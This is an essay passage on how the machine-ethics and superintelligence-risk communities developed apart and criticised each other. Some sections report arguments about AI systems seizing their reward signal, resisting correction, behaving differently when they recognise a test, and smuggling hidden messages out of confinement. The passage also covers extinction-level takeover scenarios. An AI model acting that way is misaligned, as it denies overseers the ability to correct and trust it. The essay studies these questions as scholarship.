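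Wallach worked at Yale University's bioethics centre. His talk was called "The Road to Singularity", according to *Wendell Wallach on the Singulairty*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). IEET was a think tank with transhumanist roots, and its director also spoke at the Summit. The institute introduced Wallach as a leader of machine ethics who had designed the world's first course on the subject. He was then writing *Machine Morality: From Aristotle to Asimov and Beyond*, which became *Moral Machines*.

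The fullest description of what Wallach said is a short item on the bioethics news site BioEdge, *Is Your Toaster a Moral Agent?* He asked whether a machine might have a moral advantage over people because it has no nervous system "subject to emotional hijacking". He also said it would be extremely difficult to give computers emotions, empathy, consciousness or an understanding of other minds. Afterwards he joined a panel with Barney Pell and Sam Adams, according to a 2007 list of sessions on a Hebrew-language blog. Adams had led an IBM project to build an AI with the abilities of a three-year-old child.

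Several other speakers discussed how such machines would behave. Steve Omohundro, an adviser to SIAI, said he expected any self-improving AI to have drives to protect itself and acquire resources. He published his best-known paper on these drives a year later. J. Storrs Hall, who worked on nanotechnology as well as AI, thought that fixed laws like Asimov's would go out of date, and recommended giving AIs something like a conscience. Bailey reported both talks and Yudkowsky's at some length but did not mention Wallach's. Reporters have to leave something out, so the omission is weak evidence of how the audience received Wallach.

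Wallach continued to speak to futurists. In December 2008 he read from *Moral Machines* at a Florida colloquium on the "Law of Futuristic Persons", hosted by the Terasem Movement, a transhumanist organisation (Wallach 2010). He chose a passage with imagined future headlines such as "Robots March on Washington Demanding Their Civil Rights". He also attended one of Hall's talks on machine ethics. In the Foresight Institute's *Machine Ethics / Moral Machines postscript*, Hall directed readers to Wallach's question in the recording.

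Some futurists saw *Moral Machines* as a contribution to their own subject. The blogger Michael Anissimov called it the first book devoted entirely to Friendly AI. Hall objected in the Foresight Institute's *First machine ethics book*, but only because he thought his own *Beyond AI* (2007) had come first. Other readers complained that Wallach and Allen had paid too little attention to Friendly AI. Wallach had met the people working on Friendly AI at the Summit, but their work was not central to his book.

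### Two SIAI papers in Tokyo, 2009

Carl Shulman, Henrik Jonsson and Nick Tarleton took SIAI's ideas to an academic audience in October 2009, at the Asia-Pacific Computing and Philosophy Conference at the University of Tokyo. They contributed two three-page papers, both addressed to machine ethicists.

Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton published two papers on machine ethics in 2009. In *Machine ethics and superintelligence*, they asked machine ethicists to consider machines at least as capable as people, as well as the robots expected in the next few years. In *Which consequentialism?*, they pointed out that theories that judge actions by their results leave many details open, and concluded that machine ethicists needed help from moral psychology. In both papers, they treated machine ethics as a field worth joining and adopted its term "artificial moral agent".

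The clearest evidence that the Tokyo papers were later used comes from the superintelligence-risk community. In 2013 pedrochaves and Kaj_Sotala built the LessWrong wiki entry *Moral Divergence* around *Which consequentialism?* Sotala also cited its three authors in a survey of AGI risk he wrote with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. The Tokyo papers therefore helped people who already worried about superintelligence to describe machine ethics, but it is much harder to show that they changed what machine ethicists did.

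People around SIAI kept going to such conferences. In 2010 Shulman and Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute contributed a paper on the Singularity to the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy.

### The LessWrong discussions, 2011

In 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, soon to be SIAI's director, tried to interest LessWrong's readers in academic work. *A brief overview of machine ethics* introduced them to that field's literature. In it he recalled his earlier complaint that people on the site seldom read or cited the scholarship on their favourite subjects, although Yudkowsky had named scholarship as a virtue of rationality.

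One commenter, who had time to read only some of the papers, found little in them for Friendly AI and described a machine that tracks its owner's hunger and blood glucose as "not very relevant". Another noted that Yudkowsky had told people to study many sciences but had not said whether they should cite a literature after deciding that nobody in it had the right approach. Studying a literature is different from citing it, so a missing reference in work from this period does not prove that the author had never read the source.

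Muehlhauser asked for little. In another thread he agreed that poring over mainstream philosophy was not the best use of almost anyone's time, though he thought that philosophers made useful contributions and that nobody should ignore them. He himself wanted to write short, well-referenced overviews of the subjects that mattered for Friendly AI.

He also posted a draft history of Friendly AI for a planned FAQ. He grouped Peter Danielson, Luciano Floridi, Allen, the Andersons and the roboethicists as one "machine ethics" literature, and wrote that Friendly AI researchers "do not regularly cite" it. His example was *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky for a Cambridge handbook. The choice was pointed, because the chapter began with near-term ethical problems that machine ethicists had been discussing for a decade. Bostrom, at least, must have known that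 the field existed, since he had taken part in the Baden-Baden workshops.

Readers asked Muehlhauser to add a reason. One suggested that most machine ethicists wanted to attach a moral module to a finished AI, while Friendly AI researchers wanted to build ethics in from the start. Another asked whether machine ethicists cited the Friendly AI literature. Nobody in these threads counted citations, so the discussions are better evidence of what people in the community believed than of how often each group cited the other.

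### Two shared publications, 2012 and 2013

Muehlhauser and Louie Helm soon contributed "The Singularity and Machine Ethics" to *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), an academic volume published by Springer and edited by Amnon Eden, Johnny Søraker, James Moor and Eric Steinhart. Moor had defined the task of computer ethics in 1985 and written for the 2005 machine ethics symposium. As an editor of this book, he also worked with people from SIAI, which made him one of very few people connected to all three communities.

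The editors devoted much of the volume to the intelligence explosion, including its possible dangers. Another part covered the transhumanist idea that people might enhance their own minds until they were no longer recognisably human. Muehlhauser wrote a second chapter with Anna Salamon, also of SIAI. Omohundro contributed a chapter, and Goertzel wrote one with Richard Loosemore.

Sotala and Yampolskiy later cited all four of these chapters in their survey. As with the Tokyo papers, writers on AGI risk built on the book, but its influence on machine ethicists is uncertain.

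In 2013 Guarini introduced an issue of the philosophy journal *Topoi* on machine ethics. In its opening paper, Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox considered which machines more intelligent than people should be built and how safety engineering could prevent them from doing harm.

The rest of the issue was closer to the field's usual work. Thomas Powers asked whether a computer could be a moral agent even if people could not wrong it. Gregory Reed and Nicholas Jones tried to construct a measure of evil that might help with military decisions. Paul Bello and Bringsjord argued that studying how people assign causal responsibility could help machines interact with people, and Guarini used neural networks to compare moral cases.

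Guarini, Powers, Bello and Bringsjord had all written for the 2005 symposium, where Hibbard, by his own account, could get only a poster. Eight years later, their papers appeared in a journal issue that opened with a paper on superintelligence. This is the best evidence that machine ethicists had become more willing to include the subject, though a single issue depends heavily on its editor. Guarini himself noted that machine ethics was not usually taken to include the question of whether to build highly intelligent machines, which he placed in a related subject, the ethics of building intelligent machines. The opening paper was also the only one in the issue mainly about machines more intelligent than people, so its authors had gained a place in the journal without drawing the other contributors into the topic.

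### "Two separate groups"

By this time people on both sides were describing the separation in print. In a chapter of the anthology *Robot Ethics* (2012), Allen and Wallach answered the complaint that *Moral Machines* had neglected Friendly AI. They wrote that "two separate groups" concerned with the safety of robots and software had emerged: the machine ethics community and the "singularitarians", of which they gave SIAI as an example. They thought the groups had formed around different expectations of how sophisticated machines would become in the next twenty to fifty years.

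Allen and Wallach were polite about SIAI's research. They agreed that a reliable way to keep an advanced AI's goals stable would clearly be valuable for artificial moral agents, but doubted whether anyone would find one soon. They also saw more projects that could bring the two communities together, "a prospect we encourage". Allen was blunter in a December 2011 essay, writing that many believers in the Singularity "assume a lot", beginning with the idea that intelligence is fundamentally a matter of computation.

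The overture had a cool reception on LessWrong. One user who posted the passage from *Robot Ethics* judged that there was "not much to this", but also described Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter as another step toward connecting the two communities. At least one commenter agreed with Allen and Wallach that nobody yet knew what an AGI would look like.

Sotala and Yampolskiy described the split from the AI risk side in "Risks of the Journey to the Singularity", a 2017 chapter based on their survey. They wrote that "two separate communities" had in practice studied automated moral decision making. An "AI risk" community concentrated on advanced AGI, and a machine ethics community concentrated mostly on uses of existing AI. They said they had left out machine ethics papers that seemed too narrow for their purposes, including most of those on military robots.

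The two statements agree, but they are not independent, since Sotala and Yampolskiy cited Allen and Wallach as one of their sources for the division. The groups were also still reading each other's work. Although they left out so much, Sotala and Yampolskiy cited at least seven works on machine ethics, four of them by Allen and Wallach, alone or with Smit. Both pairs counted only two groups, because computer ethicists were not trying to program moral decisions and had taken little part in the exchange since Stahl went to Baden-Baden.

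## What did each side say was wrong with the other's approach?

Writers on superintelligence argued that machine ethicists' methods would fail in a machine more capable than its makers. Machine ethicists and computer ethicists replied that nobody knew how such a machine would work, that a Friendly AI would not stay friendly, or that the whole subject was a distraction. Much of the disagreement arose because the two sides had different machines in mind. A method that works well enough in a robot that reminds patients to take their pills can be useless in a machine that can outwit anyone who tries to switch it off.

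### Machines that people can correct

Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton made the mildest of these criticisms in 2009, in the paper called "Machine ethics and superintelligence". In outline, Shulman and colleagues argued:

1. Machine ethicists design for machines whose autonomy lies somewhere between that of existing programs and that of people.
2. They expect people to develop these machines step by step, and expect the machines to work within a human society.
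3. Those conditions make it much easier to design a machine that behaves well.
4. The conditions may not hold for machines as capable as people, or more so.
5. The effects of such machines could be very large, so it is worth studying their problems in advance.

Most machine ethicists would have accepted the first two premises, since Colin Allen and the Andersons described their own work in much the same way. The third is plausible too. If EthEl, the Andersons' reminder system, nagged a patient too often, they could change its scores, and the patient would only have been annoyed. If a machine could prevent its makers from changing it, they could not correct their mistakes. Shulman and colleagues granted that the usual assumptions fitted the near future well, so they were asking machine ethicists to extend their work. Their argument does not settle how urgent the extra work is, which depends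 on when such machines are likely to arrive.

Allen and Wallach answered this kind of complaint in their 2012 chapter by comparing methods for keeping an advanced AI's goals stable with machine learning. Nobody doubted that learning would help a machine acquire moral skills, they argued, but talk about applying sophisticated learning methods was speculation until engineers had them. They thought the same was true of methods for keeping goals stable. They thought it better to improve the moral abilities of existing machines and build on the results. The comparison looks weaker now in one way, because machine learning improved enormously over the next decade, and some earlier speculation about its moral uses would have been good preparation.

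One reader who agreed with Allen and Wallach suggested building an AI less intelligent than a person and watching how it behaved before designing a safer one. A critic replied that some lessons would not apply to a more intelligent system, and that a clever enough system might give its examiners misleading data. Both points have held up, since researchers in 2026 learn a great deal about safety from experiments on existing models but also have to allow for models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

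### A moral theory carried out to the letter

In their other 2009 paper, Shulman and colleagues examined consequentialism, the family of theories in which an action's rightness depends on its results. Some machine ethicists had proposed it as an organising principle for artificial moral agents. Shulman and colleagues objected that it has many "free variables", or choices the theory leaves open. As pedrochaves and Kaj_Sotala explain, someone who wants to maximise pleasure must decide how much each pleasant or painful experience counts. Someone who wants to satisfy preferences must say what a preference is, and whether it is enough for people to believe they got what they wanted. Both must decide how to compare and combine different people's wellbeing.

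These choices can reverse a machine's decision. Suppose ten people each have a wellbeing of 8, so the total is 80 and the average is 8. Creating ten more people, each with a wellbeing of 2, would raise the total to 100 but lower the average to 5. A machine would therefore create them if it maximised the total, but not if it maximised the average.

Human consequentialists disagree about all this and still behave much like one another, but Shulman and colleagues thought it would be a mistake to expect the same of machines. Drawing on psychology, they argued that people's moral decisions come mostly from unconscious intuitions, and that people largely use theory to justify those decisions afterwards. A machine with only the theory would lack any intuition that its designers had failed to write down. The argument needs only the weaker claim that intuitions stop people from following a theory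 to conclusions they find monstrous.

The moral psychology that Shulman and colleagues recommended can describe people's intuitions, but some intuitions are prejudices, so somebody must still decide which ones a machine should share. *Machine ethics and preference utilitarianism* tries to settle what a machine's goal should be by defending the fulfilment of preferences as the most plausible option. It also favours a continuous scale of moral standing, but designers would still have to decide where each being belongs on it.

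*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012), a version of a chapter for *Singularity Hypotheses*, presented the worry about explicit theories as a thought experiment. Muehlhauser and Helm described a "machine superoptimizer", which is very good at achieving its goals, whatever those are. They avoided the word "superintelligence" because people associate intelligence with virtues such as honesty.

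In the thought experiment, an unstoppable genie announces that it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe for ever. If you have none ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory anyone states to it. Muehlhauser and Helm called it the Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly what people tell it, with unwanted results. The genie's two important properties are "superpower", which lets it achieve its goals by methods nobody expects, and "literalness", which means that it recognises only precise rules and values.

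Suppose you give a superoptimizer the goal of hedonistic utilitarianism, which holds that people should produce as much pleasure as possible. It needs a definition of pleasure. In the neuroscience that Muehlhauser and Helm cite, pleasure is a "gloss" that certain regions of the brain add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. To maximise this gloss in human beings, the superoptimizer could use drugs or surgery to add as much of it as possible to everything people feel. It might find it easier to rewire everyone to get the greatest possible pleasure from lying motionless on the ground.

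A broader definition counts as pleasure anything that works as a reward signal in any mind, including a digital one. Under that definition, people are an inefficient use of matter, and the superoptimizer could fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each with its reward signal set to the highest number it can hold. Most people would hate both outcomes, so Muehlhauser and Helm inferred that pleasure is not the only thing people value.

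Other theories had similar problems. A machine that minimises human suffering could painlessly kill everyone. A machine that satisfies human desires would have to handle desires that are inconsistent within one person and conflict between people. It might also satisfy more desires by changing what people want than by changing the world to suit them.

Muehlhauser and Helm's general argument is that nobody should give a superoptimizer an existing moral theory as its goal, because it would carry out the theory literally and with enormous power, and every existing theory has terrible results when carried out in this way. They admitted that they had not shown this for every theory, and left readers to test many others, including W. D. Ross's prima facie duties, which the Andersons had used in MedEthEx. A committed hedonist could also reply that dislike of a universe full of tiny blissful minds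 is just a prejudice. But the choice is irreversible, so even people who think hedonism is probably true have a strong reason not to risk everything on it.

The assumption that a superintelligent machine would take instructions literally is harder to defend. *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (Yampolskiy, 2012) describes the paradox as the fear that superintelligent machines will be "too dumb to possess commonsense". Yampolskiy imagined telling a machine to make all people happy. It might kill everyone, since no unhappy people would then remain, or give everyone plastic surgery to fix a permanent smile in place. Any human would understand that nobody wanted this, and it is unclear why a superintelligence would not.

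Muehlhauser and Helm answered that common sense is a collection of human psychological adaptations, which an artificial mind might not have. Like Yudkowsky's example of the tiny smiling faces, this argument is more convincing about an artificial mind's motives than about its understanding.

Developers in 2026 train a neural network on human writing and adjust it with feedback, rather than entering a moral theory as its goal. Unlike the genie, the resulting model usually interprets ordinary requests as intended. But models sometimes get a high score in training without doing the task the score was supposed to measure. Muehlhauser and Helm's worry about literalness therefore applies better to the scores than to the model's understanding of words. They had explicitly set aside reinforcement learners, which learn by trial and error from rewards, and thought such machines might never become superintelligent.

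### Rules, cases or rewards?

Muehlhauser and Helm also rejected the two main methods of machine ethics, top-down rules and bottom-up learning. They argued that a rule outside a superoptimizer's goals would be an obstacle to those goals, and the machine could delete the rule from its program or build another machine without it. If designers made the rule part of the goal, they would have to define its terms. Defining "harm" in "do not harm humans" as a kind of pain in the brain, for example, would raise the same difficulties as defining pleasure.

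Muehlhauser and Helm argued against learning from cases by repeating a story from Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two critics of AI. In the story, the army trains a neural network to recognise tanks in photographs of a forest. The network also succeeds on photographs it has not seen before, but it fails on a new set taken later. Somebody then notices that all the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. MedEthEx had a similar weakness on a small scale, because more than one rule fitted its four training cases.

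Muehlhauser and Helm concluded that a goal system must be explicit to be safe. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their chapter, where they argued that people cannot state their values explicitly because they do not know them. In one experiment they cite, men chose the more attractive of two women from photographs. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the pictures before asking the men to explain their choice. Most of the men did not notice and readily explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. One said he liked her smile, although the woman he had first chosen looked solemn.

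They proposed specifying a procedure for finding the values instead of the values themselves. They recommended extrapolating people's wishes, as in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, so that the machine would serve the desires people wish to have. Mary, for instance, wants cake but wishes she didn't. They suggested starting with the human brain, which may contain several systems for valuing things, including a deliberate one and a habitual one. People's choices may be inconsistent because these systems compete. If the deliberate system is consistent, researchers might be able to extract a person's real preferences from it.

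This idea can be tested, but consistency doesn't prove goodness, since a person can deliberately and consistently pursue revenge. Muehlhauser and Helm also left open whose values the machine should extrapolate and how, so their procedure has free variables too.

Bill Hibbard had objected to explicit ethics from the opposite direction, in the *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*. Hibbard regarded reinforcement learning as the essence of intelligence. To work out which of its many actions led to a reward (the credit assignment problem), a learner builds a model of causes and effects in the world, and Hibbard thought logic and symbols were parts of this model. What the machine learns from experience is therefore liable to override moral rules written in logic. Hibbard wanted designers to put ethics into the rewards.

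A care robot with a rule against deceiving patients might learn that they take their pills more reliably if it tells them the doctor is on the way. Whether the rule forbids this depends on what the robot counts as deception, and if it learned that concept from experience, later experience can change it. Hibbard's argument is convincing for a machine that learns its concepts, but it does not apply to MedEthEx, whose scores and categories came from people and stayed fixed. The machine ethicists at the symposium could have accepted his argument without changing their programs.

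Putting ethics into rewards creates other problems. Muehlhauser and Helm noted that a reinforcement learner may take control of its own reward signal, and so collect rewards without doing what they were meant to encourage. Designers also have to decide what to reward, and a poor choice could lead to the smiling dolls that Hibbard's online critics had imagined. Still, Hibbard was largely right about method. The leading systems of 2026 acquire their abilities by learning, often with reinforcement, and hardly anyone tries to control them with moral rules written in formal logic. Some developers write principles in ordinary language and use them to train the model.

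The philosopher Jonathan Dancy reached a similar view of rules without any theory of AI. In a 2011 forum exchange accompanying Allen's essay on moral machines, Dancy argued that no set of principles determines what is right in every situation. Whether someone has been negligent, for example, is a matter of judgement, and small differences between cases can change the answer. He argued that a machine needs only to choose the appropriate action, as a wise person would, and does not have to follow principles or regret the duties it could not perform. He thought a neural network might learn to do this from cases, as children do, and that engineers could then copy the skill directly into other machines.

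Allen agreed that no higher principle settles every conflict, but still regarded principles as useful rules of thumb, especially for judging an action afterwards. Dancy's suggestion has held up well as a description of engineering, since developers train a network once and run many copies of it. But copying spreads mistakes as efficiently as good judgement, and the warning in the tank story applies to Dancy's learner as much as to any other.

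### Proof in place of moral judgement

Roman Yampolskiy wanted to replace machine ethics altogether. *Artificial intelligence safety engineering: Why machine ethics is a wrong approach*, his 2011 paper, called it misguided to let machines make ethical decisions and challenged researchers to build systems that could prove they were safe even while improving themselves. *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, the expanded 2013 version by Yampolskiy and Fox, complained that most work on machine ethics did little more than argue about which school of ethics to program. That complaint is unfair to the Andersons, who built working systems, but few machine ethicists had dealt with machines more intelligent than people.

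The case for replacing moral judgement with proof has four main steps:

1. A machine more intelligent than people can get round any rule they impose on its behaviour.
2. A machine far more powerful than any government has no need to fear punishment or to trade with people.
3. A machine that deliberates about right and wrong may reach the wrong answer, and even a machine that passes a moral Turing test has shown only that it can predict people's moral opinions, not that it will act on them.
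4. Designers must therefore give the machine safe goals from the beginning, and it should be able to prove that each new version of itself will keep them.

Robin Hanson disputed the second step. He thought people should care mainly that robots obeyed the law, because robots that used the same law to keep peace among themselves would also respect human property. Yampolskiy and Fox replied that a single machine stronger than the state could ignore the law. Unlike in many exchanges between the communities, both sides were discussing the same superhuman machines. They disagreed about whether there would be many such machines, able to restrain one another, or one that dominated the rest.

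The third step contains a good criticism of the moral Turing test. Language models have made this criticism more important, since a model's fluent answer to a moral question is poor evidence of how it will act on its own. But the step does not remove the need for moral judgement. Yampolskiy and Fox wanted machines that maximise "what humans value", and they acknowledged that these values are complex and inconsistent and vary between people and societies.

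The AI risk researchers who criticized machine ethics wrote that a safe superintelligence would protect freedom, for example, subject to the need to preserve other human values. Suppose the machine could prevent hundreds of deaths a year by stopping people from climbing mountains. To decide whether to do so, it would have to weigh freedom against life, which is the kind of question they had blamed machine ethicists for debating. A proof that the machine will do what its specification requires would not settle the question, because it can't show that the specification is right.

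*The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, published in The New Atlantis, made a similar point in a political objection to Yudkowsky's early proposals. It says that one approach to moral machines uses rules to avoid the question of the robot's inner life, which leaves people to decide which rules to choose. An extract in the same journal adds that declaring pain, death and bodily alteration to be absolute wrongs does not help when one of them is the only way to avoid another, as when a surgeon has to amputate a leg to save a life. It concludes that Friendly AI theorists had "just closed their eyes" to the difficult questions. That is too harsh on Yudkowsky, who proposed coherent extrapolated volition in response to those questions, but it is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks that engineering makes them unnecessary. More recently, Baum and Slavkovik observed in *Aggregation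 Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that machine ethicists typically combine moral considerations and alignment researchers typically combine the views of different people, often without stating how.

The demand for proof also faces a mathematical obstacle, which Yampolskiy and Fox themselves described. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Suppose a machine designs a successor that reasons by the same formal rules. To approve the successor on the ground that anything the successor proves safe is safe, the machine would have to prove that its own rules are reliable, which the theorem rules out. Yampolskiy and Fox also conceded that nobody could yet prove that a machine's goals would survive self-improvement, and that a single bug would invalidate any guarantee.

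Faced with the same difficulty, Goertzel and Pitt drew a different lesson in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012). They thought that guaranteeing a good outcome was probably impossible, but that developers could still make one more likely without holding back AGI or plunging ahead recklessly. Yampolskiy later moved some way towards their pessimism about guarantees. His *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (2018) describes the aim of AI safety as letting no attack get past the safety mechanisms, and calls that level of performance unachievable.

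In the meantime, Yampolskiy and Fox proposed confining a dangerous AI and asking it only "safe questions". For example, a scientist with two possible cures for cancer, each of which takes three years to test, could ask the AI which to test first. A wrong answer would delay the cure by three years, but people could check the result for themselves, and a one-word answer leaves little room for a hidden message. The method is useful only when people already have candidate solutions, and Yampolskiy and Fox regarded all confinement as a stopgap. They also wanted boards of experts to review AI research, much as universities review medical experiments, and to have the power to restrict or ban work on AGI.

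These practical proposals have held up better than the demand for proof. No developer in 2026 has a mathematical proof that a leading AI system has safe goals, and it is hard even to say what such a proof would have to show about a large neural network. Developers rely instead on tests, monitoring and limits on access, which reduce the risk but don't eliminate it.

### Would an AI keep its goals?

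Computer ethicists criticized Friendly AI directly in "Why 'Friendly AI' Won't Work", a paper at ETHICOMP in September 2008. The conference listing from Southern Connecticut State University (2008) credits the paper to Thomas Blake, Bernd Carsten Stahl and N. B. Fairweather, though the abstract reads like Blake's own argument, since it uses "I" throughout and refers to his earlier work. Writers on AI risk knew of the paper, since *AI risk bibliography (draft)* includes it despite leaving out most of machine ethics.

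Blake, Stahl and Fairweather, in *Robot Ethics*, agreed with the Singularity Institute that an AI without humanity's evolutionary history would probably not share its values. They argued as follows:

1. An agent's values come from its nature.
2. An AI that can rewrite its own program can pursue some of its goals by changing others.
3. In an AI with an alien nature, an artificial goal such as sympathy for humanity is likely to conflict with other goals, and will be among the first to go.
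4. People should therefore build AIs with a nature like their own, as social beings whom they treat as equals.

The first premise came from Blake's ETHICOMP paper of the previous year, *Technological Transcendence*, which followed Aristotle in tying ethics to human nature and asked whether cyborgs would need a different ethics. That premise is easier to apply to a cyborg, which starts as a human being, than to an AI, which may have no nature apart from the goals and habits that its designers and training give it. If sympathy is one of an AI's basic goals, it may have no deeper nature that would lead it to reject sympathy.

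The standard reply is that an agent has reason to protect its goals. Yampolskiy and Fox, citing Omohundro's work, argued that a machine judges any change to its goals by the goals it has now. They quoted an example from Bostrom and Yudkowsky in which somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die and knows the pill would lead him to kill. Likewise, an AI that cares about people would not remove that concern, since people would then be worse off.

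This is a good reply if the AI has one consistent set of goals that already specifies how much each of them matters. The AI has then already taken the value of sympathy into account, so its other goals give it no reason to remove it. The reply is less convincing if the AI's goals are a loose collection, which is closer to what Blake and colleagues described. People with conflicting desires sometimes try to get rid of one, like a smoker who takes a drug to stop wanting cigarettes. The two sides disagreed about what the mind of the same self-improving machine would be like.

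An AI that preserved its goals would preserve mistaken ones too, so Yudkowsky had wanted an AI that welcomed correction. Blake and colleagues wrote mainly about inserting directives, and seem to have given this part of the theory too little attention.

Their remedy, giving machines a humanlike nature, carries more risk than they allowed. They conceded that such a nature guarantees nothing and compared the designer's position with God's. Humans have started wars and kept slaves, usually when their victims could not stop them, and no one could stop a superintelligence. By contrast, Yampolskiy and Fox recommended machines that have no desire for freedom or status, cannot suffer and have no claim to rights.

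Later experience gives some support to both sides. Models that learn from human writing acquire many human ways of thinking, so they are less alien than either side expected. Blake and colleagues were right that trained values can be fragile, since further training can weaken a model's earlier good behaviour. But the argument about Gandhi covers only changes an agent would choose for itself, and in further training people change the model's values from outside.

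### Doubts about the singularity

Other critics thought that the machines in these arguments might never exist. In 2011 Allen argued from new work on learning, networks and the body's role in thought that programs manipulating symbols with fixed meanings could not capture flexible, intelligent behaviour. He said he still worked on machine morality because the same research was producing better simulations of intelligent agents, which would increasingly control real machines.

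The success of neural networks shows that Allen was right about symbols. But those networks run on ordinary digital computers, so their success is not evidence against the belief that computation can produce intelligence. The argument about risk also does not depend on a theory of the human mind. Muehlhauser and Helm stated that a superoptimizer need not be conscious or understand anything, so long as it is good at achieving its goals. Allen's doubt about what intelligence is therefore does not affect their argument. His doubt about how soon such machines would arrive does affect it, but that doubt looks much weaker in 2026 than it did in 2011.

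Horner presented *Googling the Future* at the same 2008 conference as Blake. In it, he attacked the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that exponential progress would lead to a singularity. Horner argued that Kurzweil had mistaken a local and perhaps temporary trend for a law of history, and had ignored the limits on growth. He also objected on moral grounds that people who believe a future is inevitable undervalue their own power to choose another. He wanted an ethics that dealt with technology in use.

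Horner's objection is strong against Kurzweil, who wrote that the singularity "will" happen. It has little force against SIAI's case for safety research, which requires only that a dangerous superintelligence might be built and that people can still influence the result. Horner also held that forecasting is flawed in principle, but if that is true, nobody can be confident that superintelligence will not arrive.

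In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), Floridi treated belief in superintelligence as a religion with three dogmas: that some form of ultraintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that humanity runs a major risk of being dominated by it, and that people alive now have a primary duty to prevent such intelligence or make it turn out well. Floridi was equally critical of "AItheists", who dismiss the possibility of true AI. *Future of AI 5* (2016) makes a similar comparison with religion.

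Floridi called singularitarian belief a dogma, which does not show that it is false, and his description only partly fits the people he was attacking. He complained that singularitarians choose dates close enough to cause worry but too distant for anyone to prove them wrong in their lifetimes. Yudkowsky's target in 2000, however, was 2010, and that date passed within his lifetime. Floridi also described a fear of domination by machines, but Yampolskiy and Fox wrote that the risk was "extinction, not domination", because a superintelligence would have little use for human slaves. *Ultraintelligent Machines*, apparently a later restatement by Floridi, still describes the danger as a machine like Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

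The first of the three dogmas has gained the most support. AI systems in 2026 do well at so many kinds of intellectual work that neither predicting superintelligence nor denying it can rest on faith. Floridi's title makes a better argument than the comparison with religion. It blames "H.A.L.", or "Humanity At Large", instead of HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001*. Human conduct does deserve much of the attention, but that is compatible with the case for AI risk, in which people choose the machine's goals and decide whether to build it.

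## Why did they stay apart?

Disagreement does not usually keep scholars apart. Deborah Johnson and Luciano Floridi disagreed about whether a machine can be a moral agent, but the Andersons published work by both in one anthology. Writers on superintelligence and their critics mostly disagreed in separate publications. This list ranks six explanations from best to worst supported and describes the pattern one would expect if each were true.

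1. The communities studied different machines and expected them at different times. They should then have met where their subjects overlapped and ignored each other elsewhere.
2. They had different ideas of how to do good: educating professionals, building prototypes, or solving a design problem before somebody built AGI. Each should then have written for the people it wanted to influence, and contact should have increased when one group needed another.
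3. They had different sources of money and different publishing habits. People with similar employers and referees should then have grown closer.
4. The superintelligence-risk community had a low opinion of academic philosophy. Its members should then have ignored even relevant work.
5. Academics doubted that AGI was possible and kept the subject out. There should then be rejected papers, and people who avoided the topic to protect their reputations.
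6. Their worldviews clashed. Academics should then have objected to the risk community's transhumanism, and contact should have been rarest where transhumanism was strongest.

### How far fields drift apart without a quarrel

Some separation needs no special explanation. In *Engineering Ethics and Computer Ethics*, O'Connell and Herkert write that both subjects became academic fields in the United States in the 1980s, and for similar reasons. Practitioners were growing more aware of the social effects of their work, and philosophers were looking for new subjects. Although a few people contributed to both fields, the two developed largely separately, and O'Connell and Herkert compared them to twins separated at birth.

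They blamed the environments in which the fields developed. Engineers have long seen themselves as members of one practical profession, and the philosopher Michael Davis treats ethics as part of thinking like an engineer. Computing grew largely out of mathematics and the theoretical sciences, where competence means skill with algorithms and formal languages. Much of its ethics therefore came from collaboration with outsiders such as philosophers, lawyers and theologians.

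As a result, engineering ethicists concentrated on "microethics", which covers individual decisions and relations within the profession. Computer ethicists paid more attention to "macroethics", which includes public policy. An engineering ethicist might ask whether an employee should report a faulty part, while a computer ethicist might also ask whether the law should let people break the encryption on a DVD. Standard engineering ethics textbooks typically had a chapter on the environment but little or nothing specifically on computers, although engineers in every branch used them.

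Engineering ethics and computer ethics drifted apart even though their researchers were not arguing over superintelligence and neither group thought the other's subject was imaginary. O'Connell and Herkert compared the two fields using textbooks, definitions and accreditation rules. They did not count citations, so their comparison does not measure how wide the gap was, but it does show that two fields with overlapping subjects can neglect each other without hostility.

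Engineering ethicists and computer ethicists also had institutional links. The body that accredited computer science degrees had merged into the one that accredited engineering degrees, and professional societies from both sides had written a joint code for software engineers. Machine ethicists and computer ethicists shared a journal and several authors. SIAI shared no degree programme, accreditor or professional society with either group. Specialisation can explain why people read mainly within their own field, but not why the superintelligence-risk community had so few of the usual connections to neighbouring fields.

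### Different machines, different dates

People on both sides thought they had stayed apart mainly because they studied different things. Allen and Wallach wrote in 2012 that the groups had formed around different expectations of how sophisticated machines would become, and Sotala and Yampolskiy distinguished them in nearly the same way. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) still starts its sketch of AI safety with Bostrom and Yudkowsky's analysis of AGI as an existential risk.

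Much of the record fits the explanation that the two communities stayed apart because they worked on different problems. The Andersons' reminder system, EthEl, could not rewrite itself, so its designers had no use for a proof that a self-rewriting program would keep its goals. SIAI had equally little use for Nissenbaum's work on software licences. The papers that crossed between the communities were mostly about what a machine should value, a problem that machine ethicists and Friendly AI researchers shared.

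But the groups often ignored each other even when they wrote about the same subject, so a difference in subjects cannot explain why. Muehlhauser made this complaint about Bostrom and Yudkowsky's handbook chapter.

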